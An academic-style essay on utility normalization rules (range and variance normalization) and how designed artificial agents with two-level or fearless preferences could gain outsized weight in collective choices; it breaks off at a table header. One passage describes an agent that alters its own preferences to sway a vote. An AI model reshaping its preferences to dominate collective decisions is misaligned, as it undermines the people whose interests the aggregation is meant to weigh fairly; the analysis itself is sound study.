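# Designing Artificial Agents' Preferences to Gain Weight under Utility Normalization Rules

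## Why preferences need a common scale, and what a designer can change

Preference aggregation combines several agents' preferences into a single ranking of options. One familiar method assigns a number to how much each agent wants each option, adds the numbers, and chooses the option with the highest total. Preferences have no natural unit, so adding them requires a rule that first puts them on a common scale. Economists and philosophers have proposed several of these utility normalization rules, and have mostly studied them on the assumption that the agents and their preferences already exist. The maker of an artificial agent, however, decides what the agent will want and how many copies of it to run, and could make both decisions with the rule in mind. This raises the question of whether some design would give an artificial agent far more influence than a human has and, if so, whether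 such rules are suitable for determining how much a being's interests matter morally.

### A utility function and its arbitrary unit

Mira's town has an empty lot, where she would most like a park, then a library, then a car park. This ranking alone does not determine how she would choose under risk, so the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 also uses her preferences between gambles. Mira can choose either the library for certain or a lottery that yields the park with probability *p* and the car park otherwise. She takes the lottery if *p* is close to 1 and the library if *p* is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, then on a scale where the car park has a utility of 0 and the park has a utility of 1, the library has a utility of 0.7. These three numbers are Mira's utility function. Between any two gambles over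 the three options, she chooses the one with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, she prefers the library to an even chance of park or car park, which has an expected utility of only 0.5.

Multiplying every number by ten gives the park 10, the library 7 and the car park 0. The even gamble comes to 5, so Mira still prefers the library. Both sets of numbers rank every gamble the same way, and adding a constant to all three wouldn't change the ranking either. As Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, states in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, if *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. The ratios between differences stay the same in every version. For Mira, the step from library to park is always three sevenths of the step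 from car park to library.

Utility functions alone therefore give meaning to comparisons of preference strength within one agent, but not between agents. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of claiming that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob, which is meaningless given only their utility functions.

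The gap matters once someone adds Mira's utilities to those of her neighbour Tom, who likes the car park best (1), the library less (0.4) and the park least (0). The totals depend on the units used for each person's utilities.

| Units | Park | Library | Car park | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Library |
| Mira's multiplied by ten | 10.0 | 7.4 | 1.0 | Park |
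| Tom's multiplied by ten | 1.0 | 4.7 | 10.0 | Car park |

Neither of them has changed their mind about anything from one row to the next, and yet each of the three options wins once.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a yardstick outside the two people. A good can serve as a common unit if an extra unit of it adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever else that person has, and this holds for everyone. They extend the idea to abstract goods that nobody could buy. When several yardsticks fit the same people, they generally produce different social rankings, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing one still takes further economic or moral considerations.

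### Harsanyi's weighted sum and the rules that fix the weights

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that adding is close to unavoidable. His theorem, in the form that Greaves gives it, has three conditions. Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. So does the overall ranking. And the overall ranking respects unanimity: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The overall ranking must then be that of a weighted sum

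*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where *x* is an option, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the individuals' utility functions and the weights *w* are positive.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because multiplying Mira's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves every total unchanged. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that a planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions may almost ignore a person whose preferences show "bad taste", or may give extra weight to someone whose preferences are far from everyone else's, as a kind of minority protection.

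A normalization rule fixes the weights by a formula that looks only at the preferences. It picks some measure *s*(*u*) of how spread out a utility function is, divides by it, and adds:

*W*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*)/*s*(*u*₁) + *u*₂(*x*)/*s*(*u*₂) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)/*s*(*u*ₙ).

The measure must scale with the unit, so that multiplying *u* by ten also multiplies *s*(*u*) by ten. Dividing by the measure then cancels the arbitrary unit, and the total is the same whichever version of Mira's utilities one started with. Range normalization divides by the difference in utility between an agent's best and worst options. Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the options typically lie from the agent's average. An agent that is indifferent among all options has no spread to divide by. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave its function unchanged, since it has no preference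 that could affect the result.

Many measures are possible, and they are not interchangeable. Amartya Sen, whom Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote, doubted in 1970 that range normalization has any special claim to fairness, because other schemes have a comparable symmetry. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) addresses the same problem in measuring how far an artificial agent's preferences depart from those of the person who delegates decisions to it. There too, the choice of scaling determines which differences between outcomes the measure emphasises.

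A spread also depends on the list of options it is measured over, the option set. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from the economist David Pearce that shows why the list matters. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the list holds only *x* and *y*, every child's spread is the gap between the two, so every child's preference counts the same and *x* wins by four to one. Peitler and Schlag then add options in which one of the other children dies instead. The extra toy now makes up almost none of each of the four children's spread, while the fifth child's loss is still close to that child's full spread, so *y* wins easily. A normalization rule can thus recover something like the strength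 of a preference from preferences alone, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Stakes, and what equal say is meant to prevent

What decides between two options is a difference. When a group compares *x* with *y*, each agent contributes

(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) / *s*(*u*),

its utility for one minus its utility for the other, on the normalized scale. Call the size of this number the agent's stake in the dispute. The arbitrary zero point drops out of it, and the side with the larger sum of stakes wins.

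The human used for comparison throughout has a long list of options, with utilities spaced evenly from worst to best. Few real disputes are between the worst and best things that could happen to someone. An ordinary dispute for this person is between two options a tenth of the range apart, which is a stake of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten such people on the same side have a combined stake of 1. An artificial agent has more weight than this human in a dispute if its stake is larger, and its stake divided by the human's is the number of such humans it can balance.

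*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020 draft) raises the possibility of artificial minds with outsized claims. It uses "super-beneficiary", a politer term for Robert Nozick's "utility monster", to mean a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Shulman and Bostrom list many routes to such a being, including cheap copying, faster thought and more intense pleasure. One route is to give a mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Another is to give it preferences of superhuman strength. They are more doubtful about this route because, as Mira's example illustrates, the strength of different agents' preferences can't be compared without a common scale. They write that rules meant to give everyone an equal say, by equalizing the expected influence of different agents, end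 up "mostly precluding preference-strength super-beneficiaries", though they object to these rules on other grounds.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord state the principle of equal say for moral theories: theories in which a person has equal confidence should, in some sense, have equal influence on what that person does. They also offer their rules for agents' preferences, where the principle could serve any of three purposes. It could express the claim that people's strongest preferences really are equally strong. It could be a matter of fairness, with the preferences of people who care more scaled down. Or, if there is no fact of the matter about whose preferences are stronger, it could set the terms of an equitable agreement. Designed preferences are awkward for all three purposes, but most obviously for the last two, which are meant to prevent anyone from dominating.

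The barrier stops the crude version of the threat. A designer who writes larger numbers into an agent's utility function gains nothing, because normalization divides them out again. But equal expected influence is an average over many possible disputes, so an agent can still have more influence in some disputes than in others. A designer may be able to choose which ones, so it could be too generous to say that the barrier mostly holds.

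### Who would design such an agent, and why

Economic theory has generally taken preferences as given. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the builders of AI systems cannot, because they have to specify what an agent pursues and even where one agent ends and the next begins. For example, cars of the same make that share their data and software updates might be one agent or thousands. Under a normalization rule, what an agent pursues affects the stakes, and how agents are divided affects the number of terms in the sum.

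A builder might exploit this for selfish ends. A developer who wants the car park could make agents that want it too, and enter them in the count. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation broadly enough to cover this, as any action that alters society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. The definition includes changing who counts as a member of society and what the members value, as well as dishonest voting. The developer has no interest in how the agents fare and could give them any preference that makes the car park more likely to be chosen.

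Someone else might want the agent itself to receive more. For example, the owner of a digital companion might want it to have a larger share of the available computing power. The owner has less freedom than the developer, because extra weight only gets an agent more of what it wants. If the companion cares only about whether someone presses a certain red button, a heavy weight gets the button pressed but gets the companion no computing power. That may still count as a benefit if well-being is having one's preferences satisfied. An owner with a different view of well-being would have to give the companion a strong preference for something worth having.

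Some builders never think about aggregation, but their agents may still gain weight. A heating controller has a single concern because its job requires only one. If someone later counts it among the agents whose preferences matter, it may have a great deal of weight in disputes about temperature. Shulman and Bostrom mention a digital thermostat that gets the same weight as a complex mind. If the manufacturer gains nothing from the result, this isn't manipulation, even in Baum's wide sense. A ban on building agents in order to sway a collective choice would therefore cover the developer and perhaps the companion's owner, but it wouldn't change the controller's weight.

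### Why this differs from lying

Most of the literature on manipulating collective choices is about people who misreport what they want. Normalization deals with the simplest such lie. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that it keeps an agent from overshadowing the others by reporting extremely high utilities. Subtler lies remain possible. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, remarks that any normalization that respects unanimity is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one agent a dictator.

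However, a liar faces two difficulties, and the empty lot example shows both. With honest reports on a scale from 0 to 1, the library beats the park by 1.1 to 1. Mira could claim that the library is as bad to her as the car park, reporting 1 for the park and 0 for the other two. The library's total then falls to 0.4, and the park and the car park tie at 1. If a coin decides, she has an even chance of getting the park, her favourite, or the car park, which she likes least. The lie leaves her worse off, because by her real utilities that gamble is worth 0.5, while the library was worth 0.7.

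Suppose we offer Mira either the library for certain or a lottery with a one in ten chance of the park and a nine in ten chance of the car park. If she truly saw no difference between the library and the car park, she would take the lottery, because it might give her the park and would otherwise leave her no worse off. She takes the library, which shows that she does prefer it to the car park.

An agent designed to have utilities of 1, 0 and 0 has neither problem. It shifts the totals exactly as Mira's lie did, but it loses nothing when the library drops out, because it never cared about the library. It takes the lottery every time, and an inspector who could read its workings would find the preferences it reports. Anyone who wants to deny it the weight would have to object to the preferences themselves, to how it got them, or to the rule that gives them more weight.

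## Range normalization and the agent that is indifferent to almost everything

Range normalization rescales a utility function *u* by the formula

*û*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*),

where min *u* and max *u* are the utilities of the agent's worst and best options. Suppose that someone has written Mira's utilities as 25 for the park, 19 for the library and 5 for the car park. The park then scores 1, the car park scores 0 and the library scores (19 − 5)/(25 − 5) = 0.7, the same number as before. Relative utilitarianism adds these scores across agents and chooses the option with the highest sum.

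Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, interpret the score as a probability. The library's 0.7, for example, is the chance of getting the park at which Mira was indifferent between the lottery and the library. A difference between two scores is therefore a difference in probability, which Karni and Weymark use to measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. A person with a stake of 0.1 in a dispute values winning it as much as a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of getting the best option on the list rather than the worst.

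### What the axioms require

One argument for the rule starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings meets a short list of modest-looking conditions. Under one of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a group's ranking of two options may depend only on how its members rank those two. This excludes strength of preference, because the evidence that Mira cares more than Tom about park versus library lies in how each of them compares the two with other options. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions. They describe the main change as dropping the requirement that the group ignore how intense its members' preferences are. Relative utilitarianism is the only method that meets the weakened conditions.

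Börgers and Choo give a simpler version of the argument, using four conditions. The first, respect for unanimity, yields Harsanyi's weighted sum. The second, separability, makes Mira's weight relative to Tom's depend only on their two sets of preferences. The third involves redundant options. An option is redundant if there is a gamble over the other options that everyone considers exactly as good. If Mira changes her mind about an option that is redundant both before and after the change, the weights must stay the same. The fourth, anonymity, requires the method to treat all agents alike.

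The condition on redundant options is stronger than it looks. Börgers and Choo show that one can turn one set of preferences into a completely different one by moving a single option at a time, always keeping some other option at the top and another at the bottom. Under the condition, no such step can change the weight that multiplies the agent's 0-to-1 scores, so the weight can't depend on what the agent prefers.

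A chain of this kind also leads from a human to a designed agent. It starts with the human's evenly spaced utilities, keeps the best and worst options fixed, and moves each option in between up to 1 or down to 0. The resulting agent divides all options into good and bad, and its scores still count in full. The theorems have some gaps here. Börgers and Choo construct a set of preferences for their proof that allows at most three options at the very top and two at the very bottom, although it contains preferences arbitrarily close to a two-way division. Peitler and Schlag note that Dhillon and Mertens's result does not cover groups in which some members have identical or opposite preferences.

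Karni and Weymark take a shorter route by adding impartiality to Harsanyi's conditions. Impartiality means that if only two people care about a choice between two gambles, and their preferences are opposite and equally strong, the group should be indifferent. Karni and Weymark also assume that for each person there is a pair of gambles that only that person cares about. Suppose Mira's two gambles are 0.4 apart on her scale and Tom's are 0.2 apart on his. Replacing Mira's better gamble with an even mix of her two reduces her difference to 0.2. Now compare two packages, one with Mira's mix and Tom's worse gamble, the other with Mira's worse gamble and Tom's better one, where a coin flip decides whether Mira's gamble or Tom's is played. Mira prefers the first package by 0.1 and Tom prefers the second by the same amount, so by impartiality the group should be indifferent between them. Harsanyi's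 weighted sum gives the packages equal value only if Mira and Tom have the same weight, and the same reasoning applies to any two people.

The proof is valid, but it yields equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale because Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference on that scale. If they had measured it in standard deviations, the same steps would have led to variance normalization. They defend their measure as natural and easy to compute with, but concede that these defences are contentious. They acknowledge that the measure treats individuals as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not". Here they follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that this assumption rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration. The assumption is a familiar egalitarian commitment among humans, but it is much harder to accept in advance for a machine built to care about one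 thing.

A theorem in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends the rule to agents who disagree about the facts. The group averages their beliefs and adds their range-normalized utilities. A designer could choose an agent's beliefs as well as its preferences, since both affect the collective choice.

### One designed agent against ten residents

Suppose the developer who wants a car park builds an agent to support that goal. The options are now complete plans for the town, which settle its schools, roads and taxes as well as the empty lot. The agent gives every plan with a car park a utility of 1 and every other plan a utility of 0. It has two-level preferences, meaning that it divides the options into good and bad and is indifferent between options within each group.

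Two of the plans differ only in what happens to the lot. For an ordinary resident, they are a tenth of the range apart, so each resident who prefers the park has a stake of 0.1. The agent's stake is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, so it outweighs nine of these residents, ties with ten, and loses to eleven. Its stake is 1 because no other difference between the plans matters more to it, even if it wants the car park only mildly.

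The agent gives up influence in other disputes to get this advantage. If two plans both include a car park, or both leave it out, its stake is zero and a single resident outweighs it. Its average advantage across all possible disputes is quite small. If half the plans include a car park, two plans picked at random fall on opposite sides of its dividing line about half the time, so its average stake is 0.5. The average stake of a resident with evenly spaced utilities is about a third, so the agent is ahead by only 1.5 to 1. The advantage reaches ten to one because the developer knows which dispute is coming and puts the dividing line there, and because most real disputes involve differences that are small for the people concerned.

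The ratio grows when the list contains extremes. Imagining one more plan under which officials torture the residents and another that brings them utopia shows why. If, for each resident, the difference in utility between torture and utopia is a hundred times the difference between the worst and best ordinary plans, each resident's range becomes a hundred times as wide, and the disagreement about the lot is worth 0.1/100 = 0.001. The agent rates the two new plans good or bad only by whether they include a car park, so its stake is still 1.

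| Options on the list | Resident's stake in the dispute | Residents who tie with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| The two disputed plans only | 1 | 1 |
| All ordinary plans | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ordinary plans, torture and utopia | 0.001 | 1,000 |

In general, if the disputed options are a distance *d* apart for each human and the human's range is *R*, then one agent with two-level preferences ties with *R*/*d* humans. The residents lose weight in the dispute about the car park because they have a great deal to lose in other circumstances. This happens even if nobody proposes torturing anyone. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes the general problem, which Arrow noted in 1951, that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to the addition or deletion of dominated options. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The paper's own measure takes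 each person's range over the undominated options only, so it would exclude a plan to torture people for nobody's benefit. A plan that gave one resident a private utopia by making the others worse off could still be included and widen that resident's range.

A normalization rule could instead measure the range separately for each decision, using only the options available. If those were just the two disputed plans, as in the first row of the table, the developer's agent would count as one voter. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject this version for two reasons. It can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three successive choices. It also makes every decision equally important to everyone, so nobody could regard a choice about benches as less serious than a choice about hospitals. They favour measuring the spread across all the decisions that might arise, which means that extreme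 options affect the normalization again.

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* excludes some extreme outcomes from the range. It defines the options as policies that the decision-maker could follow, and each policy's utility as the agent's expected utility under that policy. The range therefore runs from the worst to the best that the decision-maker could bring about in expectation, which for a town council may not include utopia. But governments can torture people, so some terrible outcomes can still widen the range. A more powerful decision-maker gives humans a wider range, which increases the designed agent's advantage.

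### The jump at zero

Range normalization gives an agent that is almost indifferent among all options as much influence as any agent can have, even though a fully indifferent agent has none.

Suppose a resident slightly prefers blue park benches to green ones. The difference is a thousandth of her range, so her stake in the colour is 0.001. If we remove her other preferences one by one, first about taxes, then schools, then her own health, her feelings about the benches stay the same, but her range shrinks and her stake in the colour rises. Once she cares only about the colour of the benches, her stake is 1. If we remove that preference too, her stake drops to 0.

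Range normalization can't give an agent's only preference less weight for being faint, because a utility function doesn't record a preference's absolute strength. Suppose one agent longs for blue benches, another barely prefers them, and neither cares about anything else. Both take any gamble that offers a higher chance of blue, even if the improvement is one in a million, and both are indifferent between gambles with the same chance. Their choices always match, so the same utility functions represent them both. Assigning the second agent's blue benches a utility of 0.000001 instead of 1 changes only the unit, and dividing by the range turns it back into 1.

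A preference can be weak only in comparison with something else the agent wants. If the second agent wouldn't cross a room to get blue benches, it also has a preference against crossing rooms, and its utility function will show the benches as the smaller of the two concerns. If the designer leaves out every other preference, there is nothing to compare the benches with, so asking what the agent would give up for them can't show that its preference is weak.

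Range normalization can greatly magnify the effect of a small mistake. Suppose an engineer tries to build a machine with no preferences about the town, but a rounding error leads it to rate one plan at 0.5000001 and the rest at 0.5. Under range normalization, the machine has a stake of 1 in whether the town adopts that plan. Anyone examining the machine to decide how much say it should have would need to distinguish a difference of one ten-millionth from no difference, because the machine would get full influence in the first case and none in the second.

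Every rule that divides by a measure of spread has this jump, because it gives all agents with any preference the same spread. Börgers and Choo set the problem aside by assuming that nobody is indifferent among all options, and suggest that such individuals could be left out of the analysis. They also report a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that no method of combining preferences over gambles can respect unanimity, treat all agents alike and be continuous. Continuity means that small changes in individual preferences never produce a sudden change in the collective ranking. A rule that respects unanimity and treats all agents alike must therefore jump somewhere, which is a reason to tolerate some jump, though not necessarily one that appears when a machine acquires its first trivial preference.

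### A one percent credence that decides everything

Moral philosophers found the same pattern. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true has to weigh the theories' recommendations, but theories, like people, have no common unit. Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization, which he called the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Each theory's verdicts are scaled from 0 to 1, and the person multiplies them by her credence in the theory, or how confident she is that it is true.

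Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord test the proposal on the case of Sophie. She has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permissible and impermissible and forbids all lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. The difference between lying and not lying is the absolutist theory's whole range, so that theory contributes 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 against the lie. If the family has four members, and each life saved counts as one happy life, utilitarianism contributes 0.99 × (4 / 20 billion), or about 0.0000000002, in favour of the lie.

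Sophie must therefore tell the murderer the truth. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord add that the result would be the same at a credence of 0.000001 percent. On these figures, the absolutist theory would still outweigh utilitarianism by fifty to one at that credence, and would stop outweighing it only at a credence of about one in five billion. They reject range normalization because they find this incredible.

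The case is more troubling because normalization is supposed to prevent this kind of takeover. They also describe a theory on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If that theory and utilitarianism assign the same value to a life, and neither is rescaled, the theory about lying controls almost every decision about lying even at a credence of 0.0001 percent. Range normalization reduces the enormous weight it gives to a lie to 1, but that is still more than enough against a theory whose best and worst options differ by twenty billion lives.

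The same arithmetic applies to agents. A 1 percent credence has the same effect as one agent in a population of a hundred, and the absolutist theory has nearly the same structure as the preferences of the agent that wants a car park. But the differences between the two cases matter for the argument.

Some of the differences between theories and people favour using range normalization among people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord observe that one can be unfair to a person but hardly to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, nobody is wronged when the theory has little effect on it. A person with few concerns may have a fairer complaint about losing to neighbours who happen to want more things. If a monk has given up everything except silence, it is not obviously wrong for noise to count ten times as much for him as for the people next door. Anyone who uses Sophie's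 case to dismiss range normalization among people has to explain why the monk should count for less.

The problem is worse for agents than for theories because developers can manufacture agents. Anyone can invent an absolutist theory, but Sophie has to take it seriously only to the extent that she finds it plausible, and she can lower her credence in theories invented to win an argument. Once a developer's agent belongs to the group, however, it counts as one member, no matter how silly its concern is. Counting members provides no filter comparable to Sophie's credences unless some other principle decides who belongs to the group.

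### Agents with nothing to fear

Designs other than two-level preferences also gain weight. A commenter under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out, as a "foible" of the rule, that it gives overwhelming weight to theories that happen to attach no importance to bad outcomes. The rule does the same for agents that don't care about bad outcomes, including agents with many finely graded preferences.

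Suppose a human's present situation has a utility of 0, her best option 1 and her worst −99. An artificial agent has the same utilities for its present situation and best option, with as many gradations in between, but it considers no option worse than the present. The human's range is therefore 100 and the agent's is 1. After range normalization, an improvement that takes either of them a tenth of the way from the present to the best counts as 0.001 for her and 0.1 for the agent. The agent's improvement thus counts as much as the same improvement for a hundred people like her. To give the agent this weight, its designer only had to leave out pain, fear and the wish to go on existing.

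*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes the rule in a way that shows why this happens. Suppose your nemesis, an agent with exactly the opposite preferences, is about to take over the decision. Your range is the most utility you would give up to stop this and decide for yourself, and the rule divides your utilities by it. The human would give up a lot, because her nemesis would choose the worst thing on the list, while the fearless agent would give up only a hundredth as much. Armstrong doubts that the worst case should matter at all, and worries that a rule that depends on it is open to extortion.

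The commenter would rather set the value of one dollar equal for all theories, so that behaviour doesn't depend on remote possibilities. Someone in the same thread objects that a dollar's value reflects only an agent's immediate surroundings, while the range reflects all its preferences. The commenter answers that actual decisions mostly concern small changes, but admits that a dollar standard could give strange results for theories in which dollars don't really matter. A designer could also exploit this standard by building an agent that places almost no value on money, because dividing by the tiny value of its dollar would make the value of everything else it wants huge.

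### Changing preferences instead of misreporting them

So far somebody else has chosen the agent's preferences, but an agent that can alter its own has a similar opportunity. Suppose it starts with Mira's utilities of 1 for the park, 0.7 for the library and 0 for the car park, and its neighbours' scores for the three add up to 5.0, 5.6 and 4.5. With the agent included, the library wins by 6.3 to 6.0. The agent cannot lie about its preferences, perhaps because an inspector can read them, but it can stop caring about the library, so that its utilities become 1, 0 and 0. The park then wins by 6.0 to 5.6, which is the result its original preferences favoured.

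The change can backfire. If the neighbours' scores had been 3.9, 4.8 and 5.2, the library would have won by 5.5 to 5.2 before the change, but the car park, the worst result by the agent's original preferences, would have won after it. When deciding whether to change, the agent faces the same risk as an agent that lies about its preferences, although after changing it no longer minds having lost the library. It also needs to know roughly what the others want. With that knowledge, it would often do well to raise its utility to 1 for every option above some cut-off and lower it to 0 for every option below.

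Range normalization rewards agents for giving up their intermediate preferences, so it penalizes agents that remain willing to compromise. The designer in the earlier example has an easier task than an agent that redesigns itself, because the designer's own preferences stay the same and the designer can build a different agent if the dispute changes.

### What the rule still guarantees

Range normalization caps every agent's stake at 1, because no two options can be further apart than the agent's best and worst. Once the agent that wants a car park has reached 1, its designer cannot give it more weight in that dispute by changing its preferences further. The tenfold and thousandfold advantages arise because the human stakes are small, and they shrink as those stakes grow.

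Having torture on the list of options cut each resident's stake in the car park to 0.001. But suppose the choice is between torturing the residents and leaving them alone, and ordinary life lies halfway between torture and utopia. Each resident then has a stake of 0.5, so an agent designed to favour torture ties with two residents and loses to three. The designed agent can therefore dominate a long series of minor decisions, but a few people can stop it from imposing a catastrophe on them, as long as it is the only one of its kind.

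The rule also has the advantage that it needs only each agent's best and worst options, not the probabilities of the options, and duplicating an option does not affect it. It gives a preference and its exact reverse the same scale, so a person who hates noise has as much say as one who loves it to the same degree. Armstrong adds that if two states of the world differ only in something nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, counting them as one state or two makes no difference to the range-normalized scores. He thinks variance normalization badly lacks this property. He calls range normalization the dumbest of the rules he compares, but concludes that it has "all the possible nice properties".

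Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord derive range normalization from one version of equal say. An agent whose utilities are all the same has no say, so one can measure an agent's say by how far its utilities are from being all the same. If distance is the largest difference in utility at any single option, the closest constant function lies halfway between the agent's highest and lowest utilities, at a distance of half the range. Equal say then requires equal ranges. By this standard, the human and the developer's agent have exactly the same say. But the measure doesn't depend on the utilities of the options between the extremes, and among those options the human has a stake of 0.1 and the agent a stake of 1.

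## Variance normalization and the agent with a single concern

Under range normalization, a designer can push every intermediate option to the top or the bottom of the scale for free, because only the best and worst options set the unit. Variance normalization uses all the options to set it. The rule rescales a utility function by the formula

*û*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − *m*) / *σ*,

where *m* is the agent's average utility across the option set and *σ* is the standard deviation, the square root of the average of (*u*(*x*) − *m*)². Subtracting *m* doesn't affect stakes, so only the division by *σ* matters. For simplicity, assume that every option on the list is equally likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call the rule variance voting.

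The empty lot example shows how variance normalization differs from range normalization. Mira's utilities of 1 for the park, 0.7 for the library and 0 for the car park have a standard deviation of 0.419. Tom's utilities for the same options are 0, 0.4 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.411. Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation. The library then beats the park, because Tom gains 0.97 from the choice and Mira loses 0.72. It also beats the car park, because Mira gains 1.67 and Tom loses 1.46.

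Suppose Mira is replaced by an agent designed to have utilities of 1, 0 and 0. Its standard deviation is 0.471, which is larger than Mira's. Its stake in having the park rather than the library is 2.12, up from her 0.72, but its stake in having the park rather than the car park is also 2.12, down from her 2.39. Tom's opposing stake in the car park is 2.43, so the car park, Mira's least preferred option, wins. Under range normalization, the same replacement produced a tie between the park and the car park.

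### Two ways to define equal say

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives two arguments that variance normalization is the rule that gives everyone an equal say. One is geometric. With two options, A and B, any utility function is a point on a graph whose axes are the utilities of A and B. The functions that are indifferent between A and B form a diagonal line, and an agent's say is the distance of its utility function from that line. A function with utilities of −4 and 1 is five times as far from the line as one with utilities of 3 and 4, so it must be scaled down to a fifth of its size to have the same say.

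The construction works for any number of options. The straight-line distance from a utility function to the nearest indifferent function is proportional to the function's standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare this to giving every agent the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

Other definitions of distance lead to other rules. Taking the largest single deviation leads to range normalization. Adding up the deviations without squaring them leads to median-deviation normalization, which divides an agent's utilities by their average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find straight-line distance the most natural because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that it isn't obviously correct and that the choice is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

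Their other argument comes from voting theory, where a person's voting power is the chance that her vote decides an election if all the ways others might vote are equally likely. Suppose an agent receives a little extra weight, and nobody knows what the other agents prefer. The extra weight changes the choice between two options only if the others are almost exactly balanced between them. If the agent's utilities for the two options differ by *d*, the chance of this is proportional to *d*. Changing the result is also worth *d* to the agent, so its expected gain is proportional to *d*². The average of *d*² over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so agents gain equally from extra weight only if their utilities have equal variance.

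If we count only the chance of changing the result and ignore how much the change is worth, we equalize the average of *d* itself. This gives mean-difference normalization, which divides by the average absolute difference in utility between two options picked at random. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets that average as an agent's average willingness to pay to move from the worse of two random outcomes to the better. Variance normalization has no comparable interpretation because it depends on squares. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord still prefer variance normalization, because getting one's way about a pinprick matters less than getting one's way about a million deaths.

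The voting argument is partly circular, because it measures each agent's gain in units set by the normalization rule it is testing. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord turn this into a consistency requirement, that the same normalization must be used both to make the choice and to measure the gain, and they prove that only variance normalization meets it. Their proof also assumes that the prior treats all options symmetrically and that the presence of one option in a decision gives no information about which others are present. A developer who knows that the council will soon vote on a car park knows too much to satisfy these assumptions.

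Equal say in either sense doesn't give everyone equal success. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study groups that need a single scoring rule for many future rankings, such as which patients should receive a kidney first. Each voter's weights on the items' features form a vector of length one. If the items are spread evenly in all directions, vectors of equal length produce scores of equal variance, so averaging the vectors amounts to variance normalization. This equalizes only the influence voters can expect before anyone knows what the others want. If 51 percent want the exact opposite of the other 49 percent, the average points in the majority's direction and the minority loses every comparison. Baharav and colleagues propose choosing the vector with the smallest average squared angle to the voters' vectors. They prove that, for items spread in this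 way, every group then agrees with at least its proportional share of the pairwise rankings in the long run.

### What a single concern is worth

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to a share *p* of the options and 0 to the rest. Its average utility is *p*. A share *p* of the options lies 1 − *p* above the average, and a share 1 − *p* lies *p* below it, so the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

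Under variance normalization, the agent's stake in any dispute between a favoured option and one that isn't is therefore 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Under median-deviation normalization, when *p* is below one half, the median utility is 0 and the average distance from it is *p*, so the stake is 1/*p*. Under mean-difference normalization, the probability that exactly one of two random options is favoured is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the stake is 1/(2*p*(1 − *p*)).

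The human's evenly spaced utilities have a standard deviation of 1/√12, an average distance of 1/4 from the median and an average difference of 1/3 between any two. Dividing the full range of 1 by each of these gives the human's stake in a dispute between the best and worst options, which is 3.46, 4 or 3 depending on the rule. The table gives the agent's stake under each rule, with its ratio to the human's full-range stake in brackets. These figures follow from the definitions, though Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord don't calculate them.

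| | Range | Variance | Median deviation | Mean difference |
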